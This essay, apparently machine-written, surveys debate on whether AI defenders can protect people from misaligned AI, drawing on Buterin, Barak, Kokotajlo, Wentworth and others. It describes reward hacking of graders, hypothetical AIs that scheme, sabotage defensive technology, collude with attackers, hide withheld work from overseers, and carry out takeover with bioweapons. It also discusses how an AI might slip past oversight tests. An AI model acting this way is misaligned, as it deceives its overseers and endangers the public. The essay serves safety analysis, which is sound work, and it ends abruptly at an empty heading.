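# The circularity objection to defending against misaligned AI with AI

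## The claim that AI danger depends on the strength of the defenders

The circularity objection is an argument in AI safety against the proposal that people could use AI systems to protect themselves from a dangerous AI system, much as they use armed police to protect themselves from armed criminals. According to the objection, the protecting systems help only if people can already trust them, and nobody yet knows how to build a very capable AI system that deserves that trust. The proposal rests on the claim that how dangerous an AI system is depends on how strong the defenders are.

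In this debate, an AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. For example, if a programmer asks an aligned system to make a program pass its tests, the system fixes the program, even if it could have rewritten the tests without the programmer noticing.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Mild cases already exist. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, mentions a training run at OpenAI in which models hacked the grading system to get higher scores. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. The forecast also imagines worse cases. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training could check, but it is not plotting anything. The main worry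 here is systems like Agent-4, which understands that it wants something different from what its developers want and schemes to get it.

A defender is an AI system that people use to prevent, detect or stop harm by another AI system. Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app, checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours on the user's own device. It is a modest present-day example of a defender, at least when the scam it catches came from an AI.

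### The argument in premises

The relative-capability argument is the claim that how dangerous an AI is depends on its capability compared with that of the people and AI systems opposing it. It runs as follows:

1. To do catastrophic harm, an AI system has to overcome opposition: the people, institutions and machines that would stop it if they could.
2. Whether it succeeds depends on how its capability compares with theirs.
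3. By the time an AI system could overwhelm the world as it is today, its opponents will have AI as well, along with whatever else AI has made possible.
4. So no fixed level of capability is fatal in itself.

The conclusion does not strictly need the premise about opponents having AI. If danger depends on how an AI's strength compares with that of its defenders, no single number can determine it. The premise about opponents adds reassurance. Without it, someone could agree that danger is relative and still expect the first very capable system to face a world whose defenses had not kept up.

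In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, illustrates the comparison with North Korea. He calls Kim Jong Un probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived, and cites estimates that the country has more than 50 bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Two hundred years ago, a state with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today, because other states are much stronger, North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person.

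As a rough model, let A be the attacker's capability, D the defenders' capability, and k the amount of defending capability needed to cancel one unit of attacking capability. The defenders hold as long as D ≥ kA. If k is finite, some D satisfies this however large A is. The number k is a crude stand-in for what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. It varies by field, and the report cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the edge in biosecurity. The argument therefore implies only that defenders are safe at some ratio of D to A, which may be greater than one.

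### Why it bears on the "one try" claim

Much of the deepest pessimism about AI rests on the idea that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a dangerous system. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated this idea in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect the worst from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because failure at that level kills everyone and leaves nobody to try again. He attributes practically all of the real lethality to this constraint. With unlimited retries, he thinks, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

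His examples of a dangerous level include a system smart enough to design nanotechnology, get onto the internet and pay someone to assemble the parts, and a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The examples describe what a system can do, and none includes an opponent with AI of its own. According to the relative-capability argument, the danger lies in the gap between the system and its opposition. If that is right, reaching a given level of intelligence does not by itself start the one critical try.

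In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith instead places the critical moment when an AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Before then, people are safe because the AI would fail. Afterwards, their safety depends on its motives. Whether an AI has such an advantage depends partly on how strong everyone else is, so Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the world strong enough that no single AI ever gets one. If they succeeded, the critical moment would never come for a lone AI. An AI might still attempt a takeover, but it would fail, and its opponents could study what went wrong.

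Carlsmith acknowledges difficulties here. An AI that copied and improved itself fast enough could outpace the rest of the world, and he treats takeovers by several AIs acting together as a separate, harder problem. But on his analysis, the one-try claim describes a condition that people could bring about or prevent, rather than a fixed feature of powerful AI.

### Buterin's case against the *AI 2027* ending

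In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies this reasoning to the forecast's "race" ending. In that ending, a leading American company keeps using the AI system Agent-4 despite warning signs, and Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own goals. The successor and an equally misaligned Chinese rival then agree to merge into one system, Consensus-1. In mid-2030, when robots run much of the economy, Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray, and kills most people within hours.

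Buterin objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike economic and destructive ability while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet even the scenario's pessimistic branch includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He leaves aside whether AI will advance this fast, though he expects it to take longer, and whether superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task) is dangerous by default.

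He does not claim that humanity would win such a war cleanly, and he expects a full biological attack by an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever anyone does. He claims only that a high probability that an attack would even partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose.

The countermeasures work only under three preconditions, which Buterin sets out himself.

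1. Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone else's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence.

He thinks local control could increase or decrease. Some police forces have strong national command structures and others are local, and rapid change will force governments to choose between these structures again. They might all come to depend on one contractor, or they might combine local development with open-source technology.

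Buterin is more confident about hacking, though he admits that his view is more optimistic than the mainstream among very smart people in cybersecurity. If only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, it will find many holes. If developers have such tools too, they can fix the holes before they release the software, leaving little for the attacker to find. Buterin expects some bugs to survive, either because human intentions are hard to specify or because nobody bothers to secure unimportant components, but he does not think these exceptions cover the systems that keep people alive. He also argues that if the scenario's hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, cannot produce code without such flaws, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

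To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants a more fragmented information ecosystem, so that no single channel reaches everyone, and he wants each person to have a locally run AI that is explicitly loyal to them. He pictures a superintelligent persuader facing a person helped by a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". The analyser does not have to match the persuader, because its job is to help the person notice manipulation. If the decisive events fall within a single election cycle, as in the scenario, Buterin thinks it would be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who directly make the decisions with such an AI.

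Buterin reads *AI 2027* as treating the leading AI's ability to dispose of everyone else as a foregone conclusion, so that the only task left is to make sure this AI is benevolent. He thinks people can increase or reduce that ability. He still favours alignment research and slower progress towards superintelligence. He thinks racing to build one dominant AI is riskier on this view, because it removes the means of resisting that AI if it turns out misaligned. Kokotajlo (2025) shares this worry in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* but disputes much of the rest of Buterin's argument. Buterin calls both his own arguments and the scenario speculative.

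How strong the defenders are relative to the leading AI depends on how AI systems grow. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin observed that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, while under faster-than-exponential growth a small lead widens. In a toy calculation, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. If both double every year, the lead is still 10 per cent after a decade. If instead each system's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, then dx/dt = x², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t). The lead is then 22 per cent at t = 0.5, and by t = 0.9 the leader is at 110 and the follower at 10, so a second-strongest AI that began only "slightly less" capable is badly outmatched.

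The number of serious competitors also matters. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company. A later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives that company two strong rivals only a month behind. It includes them because a few companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. This is closer to the conditions required for Buterin's argument to hold, though how much advantage a one-month lead gives again depends on the growth rate.

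### Barak on surviving some misaligned AIs

Buterin's case concerns one misaligned system at the top. Barak claims more broadly that humanity can survive misaligned superintelligence, provided that aligned systems hold enough of the total power. He grants that humanity would be doomed if the only superintelligence were bent on destroying it.

As a first approximation, Barak measures intelligence in compute, the processing power that AI runs on. People and AIs can use compute for attack, defence or neutral commercial work. Order holds today because the resources that go into policing, defence and welfare far exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. More intelligence lets both attackers and defenders do more with the same resources, so Barak expects today's equilibrium to last as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

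By "dominates" he means a wide margin. In a comment on the cross-posted essay, he says the ratio should be like the one between the United States and North Korea, and that the nuclear ratio between the United States and Russia would not be enough. To secure this margin, he wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to go to safety work, including research and monitoring, at all times. He opposes a plan in which developers first use AI to solve safety and only then deploy it widely, because he expects no clear gap between those stages.

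Barak accepts that intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, which in the inequality above means a larger k, but he doubts that it could make k unbounded. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately harder than small ones. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack, for example, is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller attacks. He also questions whether intelligence is what attackers usually lack. Looking at Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the Hamas attack of 7 October, he thinks it was often the defender who could have used more of it.

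Barak therefore rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" that some level of technological development devastates civilisation by default. He argues that if aligned superintelligent systems dominate, they will be the first to discover a dangerous technology, such as a cheaper route to nuclear weapons, and people will have time to prepare. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on worlds with one or many superintelligences, similarly suggests that humanity may survive in a world with many, even if any given one is not very likely to be aligned, as long as a critical mass of them are.

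Barak's idea of alignment is closer to professional conduct than to benevolence. He wants a system to follow its specification exactly where it is clear, and elsewhere to follow the specification's spirit in a way ordinary people would judge reasonable, even when an adversary supplies part of the system's input. He adds that nobody yet knows how to achieve this robustly. He does not promise safety or deny that a misaligned superintelligence could do massive harm. He thinks the outcome depends on the world in which such a system operates, the goals people use other superintelligent systems to pursue, and the mechanisms that keep those systems working towards their specified goals.

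## The objection that the defending AI must itself be aligned

Buterin and Barak both count AI systems among the defenders. The circularity objection to this is that people who knew how to make a very capable AI system defend them reliably would already have solved most of the problem that made them want a defender.

### Two conditions on a defender

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a short answer written for newcomers, gives two conditions for this defence to work. People would need to learn how to align the defending AI reliably, and that AI would need to keep a strong strategic advantage over any unaligned AI. Whether it could keep that advantage depends partly on the offence-defence balance and partly on the alignment tax, meaning the capability, time or money that developers give up to make a system aligned.

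The inequality from the relative-capability argument shows how much the outcome depends on the defender's goals. The defending capability D can be split into H, what people have without AI, and x, the capability of the AI system they add. If the system defends them, people hold out as long as H + x ≥ kA. If it does nothing, they hold out only if H ≥ kA, and if it joins the attacker, only if H ≥ k(A + x). For example, if k = 1, H = 20, A = 50 and x = 60, people have 80 against 50 when the system defends them, 20 against 50 when it does nothing, and 20 against 110 when it joins the attacker. Making the system more capable helps people in the first case and hurts them in the last, so extra capability cannot make up for the wrong goals.

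The strength of this objection depends on why the attacking AI is misaligned. If a criminal gang trained it to do harm, the police may well have a sound system of their own, and the objection is only that the defender might betray them, which could be said of any guard. The objection is much stronger if a well-meaning company tried to make the AI obedient and failed because nobody knows how to align a system that capable. Anyone who builds a defender of similar capability at about the same time with the same methods then faces the same problem, so the reason the attacker is misaligned is also a reason to doubt the defender.

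The objection is therefore stronger against some versions of the proposal than others. AISafety.info presents defensive AI as an answer to people misusing AI, with the "good guys" in control of the defence, and adds only in a footnote that it might also apply to misaligned AI. Defenders need better resources than the criminals to counter misuse, but to counter misalignment they need knowledge that the builders of the dangerous system lacked.

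The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do) with good goals would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, and the good systems may lack resources. People may also not trust them enough to let them act, and an aligned defender is of little use if nobody can tell that it is aligned. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* reaches a milder conclusion. It favours several layers of defence, each covering gaps in the others, but finds the balance between attack and defence so uncertain that humanity could face an existential threat even after a technical solution to alignment.

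A defending AI also has to exist before the attack. Commenting on Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that some users develop in long conversations with chatbots) and why nobody had built it beforehand. The lack of one product is weak evidence about how governments would respond to a threat to their survival. But it is relevant to the premise that an AI's opponents will also have AI, because they might not use theirs against the danger in time.

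### Armed protectors

An early version of the dispute took place in 2019, after Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the online discussion that followed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal plan is to press the button, even if nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

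Zador answered that real robots are not omnipotent and that killing people would be a considerable risk for them, because people would retaliate. People might also build "protector robots" whose sole goal was to stop other robots from killing humans, and which would presumably be at least as well armed as the coffee robots. This is a simple version of the relative-capability argument. Russell called the suggestion "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve.

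Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was moderating the argument, inferred from Russell's joke that the protector robots could leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons by design and could be misaligned just like the robots they guarded against. A misaligned protector would already have the means to kill someone, which a misaligned coffee robot would first have to find. Bengio thought the dispute depended on whether people can handle misalignment. He considered it reasonable to hope so but not certain, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not.

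LeCun objected to Bengio's military description. He wrote that the defending systems would be more like police, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. That limit would make them less alarming if they respected it. But if the limit exists only in a system's objective, whether the system respects it depends on whether the system is aligned, which is the original question. A limit on what the machine can physically do would be a better answer, though Zador's well-armed robots do not obviously have one.

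LeCun also replied that if AI systems become clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives, people can build similarly powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces output such as fake photographs and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers train a generator against a fixed discriminator without an extra term to keep the generator's output varied, it ends up producing a single kind of output that happens to score well.

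Bengio's correction matters beyond that one technique. A judge with no bad intentions can still make mistakes, and a system that optimises against the judge will tend to find them. Retraining the discriminator as the generator improves helps with photographs because there are real photographs to compare with, but nobody has examples of superintelligent behaviour already known to be good.

### Plans that break when anything goes wrong

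In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth called these plans "Godzilla strategies", likening them to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. He borrowed the comparison from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens about using software to correct faulty hardware, and applied it to having one AI oversee another, having two AIs debate, and using a perhaps somewhat aligned AI to design the next one.

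Wentworth deliberately did not say which fault would make such a plan fail. Researchers already discuss particular faults, such as one AI becoming much stronger than the other, and he worried that these lists lead people to think a plan will work if it fixes every fault listed. He asks the reader to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo, with clever advisers who have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. Wentworth thinks the mayor should still refuse, because something nobody has thought of will go wrong and the city will have no way to recover.

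His case for the last step is that the part that fails is also the part that should have detected the failure. People use an AI overseer because they cannot notice the relevant problems without it, so they will not notice if the overseer itself fails. In a debate, people rely on the debaters to point out what is wrong with a plan. If developers had a better way to detect misalignment in the system that an AI builds for them, they would already have used it on the AI that builds it.

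Many readers objected that engineers routinely build reliable things out of unreliable parts. Large storage systems keep several copies of each file, and the memory in many servers corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit ones. These are fair counterexamples to Mickens's joke, but they work because engineers can use information theory to calculate exactly which errors a given code will catch and how much extra storage it needs. There is no comparable theory of AI systems. Hardware faults also occur mostly at random, whereas a misaligned system might fail precisely where failure serves its goals.

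In the discussion, Wentworth narrowed his claim, saying he mainly objected to plans whose primary safeguard is one AI saving people from another. He thought such a plan could have a decent chance if researchers had excellent interpretability tools, which let them read what a neural network is computing. But the tools would then provide nearly all of the safety, and people could probably do about as well without the defending AI.

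The objection relies too heavily on the comparison with Godzilla, because people design and train AI systems but nobody designs or trains Godzilla. Without the comparison, it is still a good argument about a limited class of tasks, those in which people depend on the AI to find out that it has failed. It is weaker where people can check the result themselves, as when they test an air filter. It is hard to say how much of the defence against a superintelligence consists of tasks of the first kind, and the Godzilla comparison does not help to settle this.

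Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar complaint in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that such arrangements mainly produce set-ups too complicated for anyone to see where they fail, and that if developers cannot get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help. They also ask whether an AI that reads another AI's thoughts would be both clever enough to understand every trick the other might use and dim enough that nobody need worry about its own loyalty.

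### Nobody to build the loyal AI

Buterin wants each person to have a loyal, locally run AI. Kokotajlo answers that in the race ending of *AI 2027*, humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Academics or small companies might work out in 2028 how to align a system of roughly human ability, but that would come too late and not be enough, and OpenBrain and its AI might well hinder them with regulation and distractions.

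Kokotajlo makes the same reply to Buterin's "slightly less" superintelligent analyser, which is that someone would have to supply it. In the scenario, no rival company has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. The Chinese company DeepCent may have a system that could compete, but it raced just as hard and its system is misaligned too. American leaders would not trust an analyser from DeepCent, and he thinks they would be right not to.

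Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, extended the point from AI systems to the things they make. In the *AI 2027* scenario, all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs belong to one coalition. If any single technology stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. This applies even to technology with no goals of its own, such as an air filter. Demski concluded that Buterin needs a world with many more independent centres of power than the scenario projects. He doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would be enough, since they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

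Elsewhere in the exchange, Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with an aligned AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in the scenario. But he doubts that such a rival will exist, because he expects the leading companies to have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business by then.

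Another disagreement is about timing. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the alignment tax to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could progress, replied that a six-month delay seems fine if spreading physical infrastructure across the world takes years. Who is right depends on whether the decisive contest is over factories, sensors and filters, or over strategies and software that a leader could use at once. Davidson added that if one laboratory with an aligned AI can protect everyone else, this is a reason not to merge all the laboratories into a single project.

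The scenario assumes that there is no loyal AI, so Kokotajlo's reply cannot show that such a world is likely. But Buterin had accepted most of the story for the sake of argument and disputed its final stage. The reply is fair on those terms, because the second-strongest AI in the story is also misaligned.

### How a misaligned defender fails

Suppose a government asks a very capable AI system to protect the country from engineered diseases, and nobody knows that the system is misaligned. This could go wrong in four ways.

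The system might monitor hospitals and airports and report ordinary outbreaks, but stay silent about the one pathogen that another AI has released. In that case, x drops out of the inequality. Silence is worse than an open refusal, because the government learns that it has no defence only when people fall ill.

A misaligned defender could also do its work badly without anyone noticing. Buterin thought that a world with the scenario's technology ought to have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments on the spot. Kokotajlo answered that if the only superintelligences are misaligned, they and their derivatives would develop the device and sabotage it to the extent that this helped their plans. This can be worse than having no defender. If the device cured colds and influenza, people could come to depend on it and the government might stop paying for masks, vaccines and air filters,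 so that H would fall along with x.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that poor work would be hardest to spot in research on alignment itself. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that an AI capable of solving such a hard problem is also capable of deception, and that human researchers could not tell a correct solution from a trap. They think rejecting flawed proposals would not help much, because developers could keep asking for new ones until they got one that was still flawed but too complicated for them to find the flaw.

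The defending AI might also join the attacker. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one reason two AIs might prefer to work with each other is that they might be able to inspect each other's minds and confirm that a promise is sincere, which people could not do.

Finally, the defender might do harm with the powers that people gave it, even if there is no attacker. *The second system problem*, by the blogger dynomight, imagines a guardian AI that monitors the world's biosphere and can release viruses on its own authority, so that it can answer a "super-plague" with an "anti-super-plague" before the first has spread. If the guardian were misaligned, it could start the plague it was supposed to prevent. It has to act without asking permission to be fast enough to be useful, but this means that no human has the chance to refuse. Bengio had the same kind of worry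 about the protector robots in the 2019 debate.

### Whether people would notice the missing work

Sabotage works only while it stays hidden, and Davidson doubted that it would. He argued that if an AI kept holding back its research on defences, people might notice it failing to produce an insight it was capable of. They could then train away the behaviour, and perhaps the misalignment too.

Kokotajlo thought that hiding would be easy for the AI, and compared it with OpenAI. If the company's leaders cared about preventing a dangerous concentration of power, he suggested, they would spend some of its resources on pioneering better corporate governance and lobbying to make it mandatory everywhere. But there is no strong consensus that they should, so they can do nothing, or something vaguely related, without looking very suspicious. In the same way, the scenario's AIs could fund many impressive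 defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop them.

Davidson then proposed a test. Suppose OpenBrain's employees want better defences because they do not want to die. They ask Agent-1, an early system in the scenario, for the 50 most promising avenues of defensive research, and separately ask human experts for their top 50. If the experts propose a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence that the AI is misaligned. The company can then train the AI not to hold back, hoping this generalises to work the experts cannot check. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to go to this much trouble, and was unsure how much doing so would help.

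The test works less well when experts disagree, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the employees put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent. A saboteur would leave out a particular expert idea 90 per cent of the time, and an honest AI would overlook it 10 per cent of the time. One such omission raises the employees' estimate to 50 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to 90. But if experts disagree about the idea, so that an honest AI would leave it out half the time, the first omission raises the estimate only to about 17 per cent. That is a weak basis for shutting down the company's most valuable product. Kokotajlo in effect expects most defensive projects to be open to this much disagreement.

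The test also compares only lists, so an AI that expected the comparison could name everything the experts would name and then carry out the decisive projects badly. Training against omissions might make the AI honest, or it might produce another Agent-3, honest only where its trainers could check. The test therefore works best while human experts are still about as good as the AI, which is perhaps why Davidson applied it to Agent-1 and not to its successors.

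Kokotajlo applied the test to his own example. Outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do about concentration of power, and quite plausibly the company would be doing none of them. He wrote that nobody is protesting this, and that protest would not work anyway. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, disagreed that protest would not work. He thought that a few non-profits would achieve little, but that an overwhelming majority of civil society together with the US government would have a substantial effect, and that a company's power over its own AIs is closer to the second case.

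Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all want better defences and do not trust their AI. But he had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few employees lower down are suspicious. Those employees could see that the AI was not behaving quite as they would like, but they could not show that it was evil or persuade enough colleagues to act. If this is right, Davidson's test is most likely to happen in companies that already distrust their AI, which need it least, because somebody senior has to distrust the AI before anyone compares the lists.

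Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, said that misaligned AIs would need a way to tell whether their successors shared their goals. They would also have to keep people from discovering the method, since people could use it on them. He thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that hiding the method for a long time might be a serious constraint for AIs only somewhat better than humans.

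## Whether the argument is circular, and how much alignment it assumes

People who call the proposal circular could mean any of three things:

1. The case for AI defenders assumes what it is supposed to establish.
2. Every AI defender needs another AI to guard against it, and so on without end.
3. The defender works only if people solve the same problem that made the attacker dangerous.

The argument would be logically flawed if it assumed its conclusion or required an endless series of guards. The claim that it depends on the same unsolved problem is a factual one about how AI systems succeed and fail, and it can be true to a greater or lesser degree.

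### Assuming the conclusion

The optimist concludes that people can survive a misaligned AI even if nobody has solved alignment in general. The questionable premise is that at least one strong AI system will be aligned enough to defend them, meaning that it reliably does the defensive task they give it, whatever it would do elsewhere. Critics object that this amounts to assuming somebody has solved alignment, which would make the argument unnecessary.

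If people have solved alignment, every AI system they build is reliable on every task. If a defender is aligned enough, at least one system is reliable on the defensive task. The first claim implies the second, but not the other way round. For example, one company's bug-finder might report every vulnerability it finds while a rival company's system deceives its owners. The optimist's premise would then be true, but alignment would still be unsolved. The argument therefore assumes its conclusion only if "aligned enough to defend" means the same as "alignment solved".

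But the gap between them can become very small. If the task d is "stop anything a superintelligence might try", it covers medicine, software, persuasion and military strategy, and a system that is reliable at all of these is hard to tell apart from one that is aligned in general. An optimist who asks this much of a defender has assumed nearly everything that was in doubt, even though the argument isn't circular.

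### A guard for every guard

If no AI system deserves trust until another AI has checked it, the checking never ends. But it can stop at any system that people trust on other grounds. They might check its work themselves, read what it is computing, or give it so little power that a betrayal would do little damage.

A finite number of imperfect guards might also be enough. In the discussion under Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies*, one commenter imagined an AI called Foo and a second AI, Bar, whose only job is to notice when Foo has failed. People come to harm only if both fail, so the commenter multiplied the two probabilities. If each fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail 1 per cent of the time.

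This is right only if the failures are independent. In general, the chance of harm is the probability that Foo fails times the probability that Bar fails when Foo does. If whatever corrupts Foo always corrupts Bar too, the second probability is 1 and the pair fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as Foo alone. The commenter accepted that the two probabilities could be related. Wentworth added that extra safeguards reduce the risk only if they cannot cause failures of their own, which rules out anything like an armed protector.

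So the regress is not a serious difficulty by itself. What matters is whether the systems fail for the same reason.

### Ten systems with a 10 per cent chance

A follow-up to Wentworth's post in August 2022 suggested building many different AGIs in the hope that some would turn out aligned. It listed four outcomes for readers to rank. One has a single AGI with a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The others have ten, a hundred or ten thousand AGIs of roughly equal ability, a tenth of them aligned.

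*The Polarity Problem* uses 10 per cent as a base rate: each new AGI has its own 10 per cent chance of being aligned, so in a large population about a tenth will be. One reader replied that people who give alignment a 10 per cent chance usually mean that if developers build many AGIs, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is. On this reading, the usual way of training these systems either produces aligned ones or does not, and the 10 per cent only measures how little anyone knows about which is true.

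The two readings give different answers. If the doubt is about a method that all the developers share, the chance that at least one of ten systems is aligned is 10 per cent, the same as for a single system. If each system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, all ten are misaligned with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 per cent. Someone who thinks the two readings equally likely should average the two figures.

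| Number of systems | Shared method | Independent chances | Either reading equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | 55% |

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to share many failures. Demski's point about similar methods and data is one. Another is that a company following the leader would probably copy the leader's approach to alignment out of caution. Wentworth thinks failures would be highly correlated even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, since a change in how a system thinks, such as starting to reason about long-term consequences, could defeat many detectors at once. Another commenter on his post noted that hard drives from the same batch also tend to fail together, so people who store data on several drives have to allow for it. Lukas Finnveden, in the exchange about Buterin's essay, warned that AIs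 with entirely different development histories might still all end up misaligned.

But if the leader's method works, the companies that copy it also get aligned systems, unless they skimp on it to save money. If some do skimp, the world contains a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems, which is what the optimist needs. The circularity objection is strongest if alignment is hard for some deep reason that applies to every developer, and weaker if it mostly depends on care, money or luck.

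### What independence costs

Independent chances also have a drawback. If ten systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, it is practically certain that at least one will be misaligned, and on average nine will be. If nine are misaligned and work together, and all ten are equally strong, then x = 1 and A = 9 in the earlier inequality, so with k = 1 people would have to supply the other 8 units of defence without AI. Even if each system had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, there would be a 65 per cent chance of at least one misaligned system among the ten. More attempts therefore help if the aligned systems can contain the others, but they increase the risk of catastrophe if a single misaligned system is enough to cause one.

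*“Redundant” AI Alignment*, a blog essay, assumes that someone has already found out how to align a superhuman AI with any given person. It then uses a simple model to examine how well many copies, each working for different people, protect against one that goes wrong anyway. Each of n systems has a capability X, drawn independently from the same distribution, and a probability p(X) of going out of control. If one does, the others can shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its own.

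The result depends on how well the systems cooperate. If they cannot cooperate, only the most capable system can escape, and the probability of catastrophe is the chance that it goes wrong. Adding systems then helps only if more capable systems are less likely to go wrong, and does harm if they are more likely to. If the systems cooperate perfectly, their strengths add up, and extra systems almost always help. For cases in between, the essay multiplies the total strength of M helpers by M⁻ᶜ, where a larger c means they work together less well. With c = 0.5, four equal helpers have twice the strength of one.

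The estimates use rough guesses for these numbers, including an average 5 per cent chance that a system goes wrong and some advantage for the escaping system. If the systems have fairly similar capabilities, ten of them keep the probability of catastrophe at or below 15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Two hundred lower it to 1 per cent or less. But if each improvement multiplies a system's capability, the gaps between systems widen, and the risk later often exceeds 10 per cent even with two hundred systems.

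The essay acknowledges that its model leaves out correlated capabilities and rogue systems that hide their plans and help each other. The model also treats each system's tendency to go wrong as independent of the others'. These are roughly the concerns behind the circularity objection, so the model is better evidence about how redundancy works once alignment mostly succeeds than about whether redundancy can replace alignment.

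### If one developer succeeds

Optimists do not need to assume that every developer solves alignment. Davidson suggested to Kokotajlo that one laboratory with an aligned AI might protect everyone else. This still assumes that one laboratory solves alignment, but that is a much weaker assumption than assuming they all do.

The successful laboratory could share its method, or use its aligned AI to gather convincing evidence about whether other companies' systems are aligned, without having to fight anyone. It could also run experiments showing that standard training produces scheming, which might change the minds of regulators and engineers elsewhere. Commercial secrecy might stop the laboratory from sharing its method, but the laboratory would have less reason to withhold a warning.

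Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes how competing projects have an incentive to move fast, which could be strong enough to make them neglect safety. Having several projects gives people more chances at an aligned system, but may therefore make each chance worse. Suppose a single careful project would succeed with probability 30 per cent. When five independent projects race each other, the probability that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, but only 23 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance. They match the single project at about 7 per cent each. If all five use the same method, racing only lowers the odds. However, Forethought points out that merging the projects might reduce racing less than it seems, because teams inside one project could still race each other.

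It also matters which developer succeeds. Kokotajlo conceded to the optimists that it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones in the world. If one of five developers succeeds, and each is equally likely to, the chance that it is the leader is 20 per cent. The chance is probably lower if aligning a system slows a company down as much as Kokotajlo expects. Davidson's assumption is not circular, but it requires the successful laboratory to be close to the front, or the defensive work to be slow enough that a laboratory further back can still do it.

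### If human-level systems are easy to align

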